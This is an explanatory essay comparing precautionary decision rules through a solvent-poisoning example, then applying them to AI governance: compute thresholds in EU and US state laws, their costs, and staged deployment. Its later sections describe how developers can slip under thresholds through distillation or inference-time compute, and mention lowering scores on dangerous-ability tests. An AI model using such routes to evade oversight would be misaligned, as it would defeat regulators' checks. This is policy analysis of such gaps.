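Dominance explains why the efficiency requirement seems easy to apply to equally safe precautions. If two precautions prevent the same harm in every state, the cheaper one dominates, and a cost-benefit analyst or a supporter of the lexical rule would choose it too. On the fixed-target reading, efficiency can also decide between precautions when neither dominates. Suppose a $12 million substitute would block both routes and also get rid of a bad smell. Neither it nor the $10 million substitute dominates the other, but if the council's target is only to prevent poisoning, it should buy the $10 million one.

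Uncertain prices can also defeat dominance, since the option that looks cheaper may turn out to cost more.

### Maximin and minimax regret

A council using maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table repeats the losses from the solvent example, in millions of dollars. It omits closure, which the consistency test ruled out.

| Option | Common route is real | Rare route is real | No poisoning | Worst loss |
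|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Filter | 4 | 304 | 4 | 304 |
| Substitute | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The council would choose the substitute, because its worst loss is only $10 million.

Under minimax regret, the council asks how much worse each option is than the best option in each state. The smallest losses in the three columns are 4, 10 and 0. Subtracting each of these from every loss in its column gives the regrets.

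| Option | Common route is real | Rare route is real | No poisoning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 296 | 290 | 0 | 296 |
| Filter | 0 | 294 | 4 | 294 |
| Substitute | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The substitute wins again. The two rules only come apart if it becomes more expensive.

If the substitute costs *p* million dollars, its worst loss under maximin is *p*. The next-best option is doing nothing, with a worst loss of 300, so the council would buy the substitute at any price below $300 million. Under minimax regret, the substitute's largest regret is also *p*, because the council would have wasted the whole sum if there was no danger. The filter's largest regret is 304 − *p*, the extra loss from having bought it instead of the substitute if the rare route was real. The two regrets are equal when *p* = 304 − *p*, or *p* = 152, so above $152 million the council should switch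 to the filter.

The two rules contradict each other between $152 million and $300 million. Steel notes that different writers have proposed each as the basis for the precautionary principle, and objects that the principle can't be identical to both.

Neither rule uses probabilities, but a break-even calculation shows which probability would lead to the same choices. At $152 million, the substitute costs $148 million more than the filter and would avert $300 million of harm, so the break-even probability is about 49%. A council using minimax regret therefore behaves roughly as if the rare route were as likely as not. Clarke (2008), in *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change*, derives the general result that minimax regret recommends a precaution costing *C* against a catastrophe costing *L* when *L* is more than twice *C*. He adds that the rule implicitly treats the possible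 states as equally probable.

A council using maximin would pay nearly $300 million to avoid a loss of $300 million, as if the poisoning were certain. If geologists thought the rare route had a 1% chance of being real, blocking it would be worth $3 million on a cost-benefit analysis, and paying nearly $300 million would look absurd.

Maximin has a worse problem when a precaution might fail. Suppose the factory could use no other solvent, so the only options were the filter and doing nothing. The worst loss would be $304 million with the filter and $300 million without it, so under maximin the council should do nothing, even if the filter cost only $100. Clarke points out that maximin would keep a government from ever taking a measure that might fail to avert a disaster, however cheap the measure was. Minimax regret avoids this problem because the council's greatest possible regret would be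 $4 million with the filter, which is what the filter cost, and $296 million without it.

This may be partly why minimax regret is popular in practice. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), infrastructure planners often use it under the name Least Worst Regret, partly because it is cautious and partly because it doesn't require them to assign probabilities. Economists have also applied it to climate policy. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) considers several climate models and a range of discount rates, the yearly rates at which future costs count for less than present ones. Its analysis favors a fairly low rate of 2%.

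But regret depends on which options are available, even options that nobody chooses. Suppose the substitute costs $160 million. The filter's largest regret is then $144 million and the substitute's is $160 million, so the council prefers the filter. An engineer now offers to line the ground beneath the factory for $5 million, which would block the rare route, but the site has no room for both the lining and the filter. Since the council could now have blocked the rare route for $5 million, the filter's largest regret rises to $299 million. The lining's is $301 million, because it leaves the common route open. The substitute's is still $160 million, so the council should now buy the substitute instead of the filter, even though it rejects the lining.

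In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election spoiler, a losing candidate whose entry changes which of the others wins. They think it is a good reason not to judge options by regret.

Clarke found that comparing the largest regrets has another weakness. It can ignore the benefits that some measures against climate change bring even if the disaster never comes. Suppose a $10 million measure does nothing but protect against the disaster, while an $11 million measure protects equally well and also brings in $8 million if there is no disaster. Either measure might fail to prevent the disaster. The largest regrets are $10 million and $11 million, both in the case where the disaster happens anyway, so by this comparison the council should pick the cheaper measure, and the $8 million makes no difference. With probabilities, the council would pay the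 extra $1 million if the chance of no disaster was above one in eight.

### Which possibilities to include

Both rules also depend on which states the council puts in the table. Adding one far-fetched state, in which the solvent is harmless and the substitute is poisonous, changes both results. The loss in that state is $310 million for the substitute, $4 million for the filter and zero for doing nothing. Under maximin, the council should now do nothing. Under minimax regret, it should buy the filter, whose largest regret of $294 million is slightly below the $296 million for doing nothing.

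Leaving possibilities out can be just as misleading. When the economist Charles Manski and colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021, they assumed that one of six prominent climate models was correct. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that this assumption is unjustified, since scientists have built many other models. It proposes giving each model a degree of membership in the list of possibilities without assuming that any of them is right. Choosing those degrees may be no easier than choosing probabilities.

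The council can use Steel's knowledge condition to limit the columns to dangers that have a scientifically plausible mechanism. Toxicologists have tested the substitute and found nothing, so the council removes the added column and the substitute wins under both rules. But a danger with a barely plausible mechanism still gets a full column, and under maximin a single column can decide the choice.

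### Robust satisficing

To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough. In robust satisficing, people prefer options that give acceptable results across a wide range of scenarios. The idea is central to Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In his 2011 lecture, Steel used this method to interpret the precautionary principle. It appealed to him partly because its users search for better policies, whereas cost-benefit analysts compare the policies on an existing list.

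Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application by David Robalino and Lempert, who wanted to know when governments should subsidize energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon. The analysis had several steps:

- They built a computer model in which many different people decide how to use energy, and these decisions affect the economy and later policy.
- They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
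- They gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range. For example, the number describing how strongly economic growth responds to energy costs could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1.
- Because the possible combinations were far too many to examine, they had an algorithm select 1,611 to represent the rest.
- They identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and calculated how far each policy fell short of the best one in each scenario.

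They found that the combined policy can do better than the tax alone if people have different preferences and either the technology benefits from larger scale or people learn about it by adopting it. The last step in such an analysis is to search the full range of possibilities for cases that contradict the recommendation. Policymakers get a description of the conditions under which each policy works well, but they still have to judge whether those conditions hold.

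Suppose the town council wants to keep its total loss below $50 million. It doesn't trust the $300 million estimate, so it also considers a poisoning that costs $30 million and one that costs $1 billion. With two routes, three sizes of harm and the possibility of no poisoning, there are seven scenarios. The $10 million substitute stays within the limit in all seven, the filter in five and doing nothing in three, so the council chooses the substitute. If the substitute cost $200 million, it would exceed the limit in every scenario, and no option would stay within the limit in all seven. The council could then fall back on the filter, which stays within the limit in the most scenarios.

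However, counting scenarios reintroduces probabilities. The $5 million lining is also acceptable in five scenarios, so it ties with the filter. Then a geologist points out that the solvent could seep into either the northern or the southern wells, and the council splits each rare-route scenario in two. The lining is now acceptable in eight of ten scenarios and the filter in six, although nobody has learned anything about which route is more likely. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that a rule of this kind seems to need a measure over possible states that behaves like a uniform probability distribution. Stone's objection to treating every possibility as equally likely therefore applies to such a rule.

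The council can avoid counting scenarios by requiring options to be acceptable in every one. But then it might buy a $25 million substitute when an equally safe one costs $10 million, since both are within the limit. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing need only be a minimum condition, so people can choose among the options that meet it on other grounds, such as dominance.

The council can use Steel's efficiency requirement to compare protection without reliable probabilities. It follows the fixed-target reading if it sets a limit on harm to people, leaving out the price of the precaution, and then buys the cheapest option that stays within the limit. Mogensen and Thorstad also give a reason to fix the limit in advance instead of measuring how far each option falls short of the best one. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe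 even if they discovered that nobody could have prevented it.

Info-gap, a related method, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before an option stopped being acceptable. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, illustrates it with the Sumatran rhino. In the 1980s, conservationists compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. In a simplified version of their analysis, the main threats are poaching (probability 0.1), loss of habitat (0.3), demographic accidents (0.5) and disease (0.01). Captive breeding scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.4 against these threats, where a higher score means a lower chance of extinction. Its expected score is therefore 0.159, compared with 0.086 for each of the other two options.

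The scientists recommended captive breeding, and policymakers adopted it with disastrous results. Captive populations are very vulnerable to demographic accidents, so a small error in estimating that threat matters a great deal. Helen Regan and colleagues reanalyzed the problem in 2005 and found that captive breeding was best only if the estimates were nearly right, while a new reserve was safer if the errors were larger. Sprenger concedes that info-gap analysis only tests errors around the first estimate, so it helps little if that estimate is grossly wrong. The council has no reliable estimate to start from.

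### Leaving effects in their own units

All these calculations put liver damage and money on one scale. Ashford's *Alternatives to Cost-Benefit Analysis in Regulatory Decisions* (1981) argued that regulators should often leave health effects in natural units, such as illnesses prevented, and note when those effects occur and who bears the costs. Ashford's *Implementing A Precautionary Approach in Decisions Affecting Health, Safety, and the Environment* (2002) calls this general approach trade-off analysis and argues that it can use scientific risk assessments without a cost-benefit calculation.

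Part of his case concerns discounting. At a rate of 7% a year, preventing one year of ill health today counts as much as preventing 7.7 years of it three decades from now. Since people disagree about the right rate, an analyst can make a regulation look good or bad by choosing the rate. If the regulator instead lists how many people will be healthier and when, everyone can see what the regulation would achieve.

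Fairness also matters to Ashford. He thinks regulators might be justified in banning asbestos from brake linings even if the ban caused more deaths on the roads than it prevented in the factories, because the factory workers are a small group who bear a risk that others don't, and many of them can't easily leave. He also observes that an agency might protect 100 people from an 8% chance of death before it protects 10,000 people from a 0.1% chance. This would prevent 8 expected deaths instead of 10, but Ashford denies that it is irrational to care more about people in greater danger.

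Suppose a poisoning would give 150 people in the town serious liver damage. In a trade-off analysis, the council would weigh the extra $6 million the factory's owner would pay for the substitute instead of the filter against protecting those 150 people if the rare route is real. Most councils would probably choose the substitute. If it cost $200 million, the owner would pay an extra $196 million for the same protection, and councils would disagree about whether to choose it.

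The method doesn't tell the council what to do in that case. Ashford accepts this, because he thinks a simple decision rule would let regulators avoid responsibility for hard choices. But the council's choice still commits it to a price. Even if the rare route were certain, the council would pay $1.3 million for each person it protected. If the chance were 1%, it would pay about $130 million for each expected case of liver damage it prevented. Sunstein seems right that such figures should be written down here, even for people who don't want them to decide the matter.

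Trade-off analysis suits one part of Steel's account, the judgment about which precaution is less costly. When precautions have different kinds of costs, such as money and a drained wetland, listing them separately makes the council's judgment easier to check.

### A climate target and the cheapest path

Governments often avoid comparing different levels of protection by fixing one first. American law already contains a version of this. Ashford's *The Legacy of the Precautionary Principle in US Law* explains that, under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, an agency issuing a regulation with an expected impact of $100 million or more in a year must consider a reasonable number of alternatives. It must then select the least costly, most cost-effective and least burdensome one that achieves the regulation's objectives, or explain why it didn't. This is close to the fixed-target reading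 of Steel's requirement.

In climate policy, the best-known case, cost-benefit analyses have given very different answers. Sprenger contrasts William Nordhaus's 1991 analysis, which favored cutting emissions very little unless damages were high, with the 2007 Stern Review, which found that the benefits of immediate cuts clearly outweighed the costs. Much of the disagreement concerns the damage from warming and how heavily to discount it.

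Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids that dispute. Governments first agree on a temperature limit, such as 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Scientists work out how much carbon dioxide people can still emit without exceeding it. Economists then use a model of the energy system and the economy to find the cheapest combination of cuts across countries, industries and decades that keeps emissions within that amount.

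Working Group III of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected results from many such models for its Fifth Assessment Report in 2014. In scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C, world consumption in 2050 was 2% to 6% lower than it would have been without climate policy, with a median of 3.4%. These figures assume that all countries start cutting emissions immediately and that every important technology is available. Without carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and keeps it underground, many models couldn't produce such a scenario. In those that could, the median cost over the century more than doubled. A government can use results like these to rank ways of meeting the limit by cost without estimating the damage from warming.

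It can't use them to decide whether the limit is worth meeting. The OECD, an international economic organization, explains that knowing the cost of conserving a hectare of land doesn't show whether anyone should conserve it.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. If the response is strong enough, warming will exceed 2°C whatever governments spend. No plan is therefore certain to meet the target, so analysts can't look for the cheapest plan that is certain to meet it. They usually require a good chance of staying below 2°C instead, such as 66%. But that requires the probabilities that cost-effectiveness analysis seemed to avoid, and it leads to strange results when people expect to learn more.

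Suppose there is a 70% chance that the climate responds mildly, in which case a $1 trillion plan would keep warming below the limit. There is a 30% chance that it responds strongly, and then only a $10 trillion plan would work. A government that wants at least a 66% chance of success should adopt the $1 trillion plan. Now suppose scientists will find out which case is real before the government decides. If the response is strong, the cheaper plan has no chance of success, so the government must spend $10 trillion. Its expected cost rises from $1 trillion to $3.7 trillion (0.7 × $1 trillion + 0.3 × $10 trillion), so under its own rule the government would do better to stop the research.

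Climate economists including Hermann Held and Elmar Kriegler proposed cost-risk analysis as an answer. They add a penalty for the risk of exceeding the limit and look for the plan with the lowest expected total of cost and penalty, instead of requiring a fixed chance of success. If exceeding the limit carries a penalty of $5 trillion, the $1 trillion plan has an expected total of $1 trillion + 0.3 × $5 trillion, or $2.5 trillion. With the research, the government would spend $1 trillion if the response was mild. If it was strong, the government would accept the $5 trillion penalty rather than spend $10 trillion on the plan that works. The expected total is $2.2 trillion, so the research is now worth having. In a realistic model, the penalty grows with the amount of excess warming, so the government would still cut emissions if the response was strong.

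Cost-risk analysis solves the problem by giving up the fixed target, but the government then needs probabilities again and can trade safety for money. The town could face the same problem. If every available precaution left some plausible way for the solvent to reach the water, none would meet the council's target, and the council would have nothing to rank by the efficiency requirement. It would have to accept a weaker target, and it couldn't use Steel's requirement to decide how much weaker.

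### The chance to learn

The council may not have to make its whole decision at once. If it expects to know more in a few years, it has a reason to prefer measures that it can change and to avoid harm that it can't undo. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, trace it to 1974 work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry. The paper also describes a related "precautionary effect", which Christian Gollier and colleagues identified in 2000. In both cases, expecting better evidence can justify investing less in environmentally harmful activities now. Henry and Henry point out that both results assume known probabilities, and that an opposite effect can arise because better information will also allow better decisions later.

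Regret calculations can show the value of further study even when probabilities are missing. Suppose the substitute costs $200 million, and a two-year study costing $1 million would show whether the rare route exists. The council could fit the filter now and buy the substitute only if the study finds the route. If the solvent can't reach the wells within two years, this plan costs $205 million if the route exists and $5 million if it doesn't. Its largest regret is $5 million, compared with $104 million for the filter alone and $200 million for buying the substitute immediately.

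Under maximin, though, the council should buy the substitute immediately, because its worst possible loss would then be $200 million rather than $205 million. Maximin gives no weight to the $195 million the council would save by waiting if the rare route turned out not to exist.

The result changes if the solvent could reach the wells before the study is finished. The plan could then cost $305 million, and its largest regret would be $105 million, slightly more than for the filter alone. So the council needs to know how fast the solvent could travel. Geologists may be able to estimate this from how groundwater moves, even if they can't say how likely the route is.

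Money can also be hard to get back. If the factory spends $200 million on new machines and the danger turns out not to be real, most of that money is gone. Clarke writes that such costs favor waiting, while permanent harms such as a species' extinction favor acting early, and that theory alone can't show which matters more. The case for acting early is stronger when a measure would be useful even without the danger, because less money would be wasted if the danger isn't real. The council could also look for measures that are cheap to reverse, such as renting a filter instead of building one.

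*Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002) rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle but recommends that regulators consider the value of further information before they allow a risky activity. But the factory's owner could also cite the value of further information to justify the continual delay that Steel forbids.

To prevent such delay, a study should have a fixed end date, and any route left open should be too slow to do harm before the results arrive. The council should also decide beforehand what it will do if the results are inconclusive, so that the owner can't simply ask for another study.

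Finally, the results must be able to change the decision, and this condition is stricter for Steel than for a cost-benefit analyst. Suppose the substitute costs $10 million, so its break-even probability is 2%. A study that might lower the estimate for the rare route from 10% to 1% would be useful to the analyst, who would then choose the filter. Steel's council would still have to buy the substitute because the mechanism would remain plausible, so the study would only delay the purchase. The council should wait only for a study that could rule out the mechanism, for instance by finding an unbroken layer of clay beneath the factory.

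### What each method needs to know

The table compares the methods for a substitute priced at $10 million and at $200 million, assuming the council has ruled out closure and can't wait for a study.

| Method | What the council needs | Choice at $10 million | Choice at $200 million | Does it fit Steel's requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Which option does better in each state | None between filter and substitute | None between filter and substitute | Yes, but it ranks few options |
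| Maximin | The size of the loss in each plausible state | Substitute | Substitute | Poorly, since it rejects cheap precautions that might fail |
| Minimax regret | The same losses and a complete list of options | Substitute | Filter | Only in part, since a high price can override the safety target |
| Robust satisficing, with a $50 million limit on total loss | The limit and a range of scenarios | Substitute | None in every scenario, filter by counting | Yes, if the limit covers only harm and the council then picks the cheapest acceptable option |
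| Info-gap | A best estimate of the probabilities and a minimum acceptable result | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Poorly, since it needs a probability to start from |
| Trade-off analysis | Each effect in its own units, and who bears it | The council's judgment | The council's judgment | Yes, for judging which precaution is less costly |
| Cost-effectiveness analysis, with both routes blocked | A target that some option can meet, and the prices | Substitute | Substitute | Yes, on the fixed-target reading, after the consistency test |
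| Cost-risk analysis | Probabilities and a penalty for missing the target | Depends on both | Depends on both | No, since it needs probabilities and trades safety for money |

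## What compute thresholds cost and what they catch

Advanced AI models pose a problem for governments much like the town's solvent. Researchers can describe plausible ways a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, but nobody has a reliable probability for either. Governments could require developers to release models in steps or to limit dangerous abilities. The European Union and three American states have started with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model.

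A threshold is a trigger and doesn't make anyone safer by itself. Suppose a state requires every factory that stores more than 100 tonnes of solvent to test its wastewater. The limit only determines which factories have to test. All the protection and most of the cost come from the tests and from what people do about the results. A factory that stores less than 100 tonnes doesn't have to test, even if its solvent is unusually poisonous.

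### How developers count training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. To reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a developer would need about 5,300 of these processors for ten weeks, and more in practice, since processors rarely run at full speed.

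Developers can also estimate the total before training starts. For most language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A developer can therefore calculate the count with little effort and know early whether the duties will apply.

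People disagree about which stages of training should count toward a compute threshold. After the main training run, developers usually improve a model further by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because in their data the later stages usually added around 1% to the compute, and developers repeat them so often that recounting each time would be a burden. But they cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The European and American laws count the later stages, which seems wiser now that developers rely on them more.

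### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the lower threshold. Under the text as amended to July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The law then classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification, and it must update the threshold when technical progress requires it.

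Developers have to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, but most of the demanding ones apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

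The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two tests. An earlier version also used compute to define large developers, but legislators replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, also combines 10²⁶ operations with $500 million in revenue. Unlike the other two laws, it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

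| Law | Trigger | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Now |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue: publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize risk assessments | Now |
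| New York RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours. Above $500 million: file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Much the same as New York. Above $500 million: also pay for a yearly independent audit | Disclosure and fees from 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

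The European duties go furthest in requiring a developer to reduce the systemic risks it finds. The state laws mostly require developers to write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. A large developer could comply with California's law by faithfully following a weak framework.

### What the duties cost

The state laws contain no estimate of what a developer pays to comply, so a comparison of costs has to start from the duties they impose. The California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the extra cost of SB 53 is mainly the cost of making their reports complete and reliable. Because they already had frameworks, the law also adds less protection. It mainly stops them from abandoning what they already do and makes other developers catch up.

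Munthe also counted delay and lost benefits among the drawbacks of precaution, and the state laws cause little of either. In California, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the report doesn't delay public access. European developers might lose more, since reducing a risk can mean changing the model or holding it back.

An audit costs more than a report, but it also checks whether the report is true. Earlier drafts of SB 53 required audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators dropped the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. These changes made the law cheaper, but whether they also made it more efficient in Steel's sense depends on the target. California meets the target of letting the public read each large developer's safety plan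 at a lower cost than Illinois, but only Illinois meets the target of having someone independent check whether developers follow their plans.

Low penalties can make a law look cheaper than it is. New York's amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. A developer that found a duty expensive might prefer to risk the penalty. Regulators would then observe low spending because the developer had not fully complied, as happened with the coke oven industry.

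A given cost also burdens smaller developers more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming cheap processor rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments. If the duties cost $2 million per model (an invented figure), they would add 29% to the smaller bill and 3% to the larger. Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A fixed threshold therefore reaches smaller and smaller developers, which is a good reason for a separate revenue test.

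A compute threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects in its median forecast that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 of them 10²⁶. The yearly number grows at an increasing rate, which could strain regulators as well as developers.

These forecasts allow a rough break-even calculation. On the median figures, a threshold of 10²⁵ would catch 84 more models than one of 10²⁶. If the duties cost $1 million per model, the lower threshold costs an extra $84 million. Suppose each of the extra models might cause $1 billion in damage, the amount in the state laws, and the duties would prevent it. The lower threshold then pays for itself if the average chance of such damage is above 0.1% per model. If the duties would prevent only a quarter of the damage, the chance has to be above 0.4%. Nobody can say with confidence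 whether the true probability is above or below either figure, and the damage could be far greater than $1 billion.

### How abilities slip below a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Estimates of how fast this happens, such as those that Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, are very uncertain, so it is worth trying more than one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

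years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is the first that can give expert help with a biological weapon. Another developer could reach the same ability with less than 10²⁵ operations after about 2.1 years if *r* is 3, or about 1.3 years if *r* is 6. It would take 3.3 years if *r* is 2, and one year if *r* is 10.

The state threshold would stop catching this ability much sooner. An ability that first took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would fall below 10²⁶ after one year if *r* is 3, and after about seven months if *r* is 6. These calculations assume that efficiency improves at a steady rate and equally for every ability, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Still, a legislature that reviews its threshold every few years could easily act too late at any of these rates.

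Lowering the threshold to keep up would be expensive. If *r* is 3, regulators would have to cut the threshold ninefold in two years to keep catching models of the same ability. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute also grew about fourfold a year after 2010, so the lower threshold would catch far more models, many of them no more capable than models that people had used safely for years.

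Heim and Koessler therefore see reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but regulators should raise it if they learn that the models it covers pose little risk. Society may also get better at defending itself. If hospitals and banks can resist the cyberattacks that a model makes possible, the model's ability to assist those attacks may no longer justify costly duties, even if it did two years ago.

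### The argument over compute as a sign of danger

Heim and Koessler made the main early case for thresholds. They concede that compute is a very crude sign of danger because the two are linked only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Each link is imperfect, which weakens the overall connection. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

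They argue that compute is much easier to use than better measures. Regulators can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company that rents out processors can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer might also lower its model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, but it can't easily use less compute without making the model worse. They propose using the threshold only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer study. Tests of those models would then determine which safety measures each one needs.

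In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argued against thresholds. She called the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but her point about change has held up well. Heim and Koessler replied that she misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which serve as a filter and need not measure risk accurately. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

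In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 may still have exceeded the European compute threshold, but a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though it was the more capable model.

Models can use more computation when they answer, which a threshold on training compute doesn't measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of many answers, that can change how dangerous a model is without more training. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who pays for 50 and can recognize a success has about a 92% chance of getting at least one,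 with no increase in training compute.

Developers can also get around the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one takes 5 × 10²⁴. Under the AI Act's recitals, the computation used to generate the answers counts too, but adding 10²⁴ operations for that would still leave the small model below the European threshold. Regulators would already know about a company that made both models, but they might never notice a rival that trained a small model on the large model's answers.

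*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes keeping thresholds and closing such gaps, because thresholds remain an easy way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, by contrast, describes thresholds as suitable for getting a few large companies to talk to the government about their plans, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs. Heim and Koessler similarly think that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that strict requirements need a better measure.

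### Adding other tests

The obvious remedy is to combine compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, recommends additional criteria, thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting compute. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with tests of ability, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones.

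The EU already allows some exceptions to its compute threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through its reach or through scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The Commission can designate such a model, and the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can contest its classification. The EU can correct both kinds of mistake if officials notice them.

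American states have less room to do so. Their definition of a frontier model depends on the compute count alone, however dangerous the model is. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. From 2027 the Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that addressing it may require another law.

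Testing in two stages can also save a lot of money. Suppose a full risk assessment costs $5 million. Requiring one for each of the 165 models in the forecast would cost $825 million. If regulators first require a $200,000 test of dangerous abilities for every model, and only 20 models show any, the tests cost $33 million and the 20 full assessments cost $100 million, for a total of $133 million. These prices are invented, but the saving is large whenever the first test is much cheaper than the full assessment and most models pass it.

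The cheaper scheme gives the same protection only if the first test rarely misses a dangerous model. On the fixed-target reading of Steel's requirement, regulators would first have to decide which dangerous abilities make it necessary to assess a model. They could then compare costs only among the combinations of threshold and test that reliably find models with those abilities, including models trained with little compute.

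## What staged deployment and capability restrictions cost and prevent

A compute threshold, even combined with a test for dangerous abilities, only identifies models that need attention, so the developer still has to protect people from them. In staged deployment, the developer widens access to a model in steps, each depending on the results of the earlier ones. A capability restriction keeps the model from having a dangerous ability or from offering it to users. Developers have published a good deal about how they take these precautions but very little about their costs.

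### From internal use to general access

Staged deployment of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it first released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse or may have been unnecessary, and the release alone couldn't show which. OpenAI also couldn't control what others released, and in August two recent computer science graduates published their own version of the full-size model.

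Anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI couldn't take back a version after releasing it. Most leading developers now keep their models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. They usually widen access in four stages, and hosting the models themselves lets them narrow it again if something goes wrong.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer should learn before going further |
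|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A few of the developer's staff, then more | Whether the model stays within its instructions, and whether monitoring works when it doesn't |
| Vetted testers | Outside experts, and organizations that defend important systems | Which dangerous abilities the model has, and whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks |
| Selected customers | A limited set of organizations or paying users | How often people misuse the model, and how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work |
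| General access | Anyone who signs up | Whether to tighten the safeguards or narrow access again |

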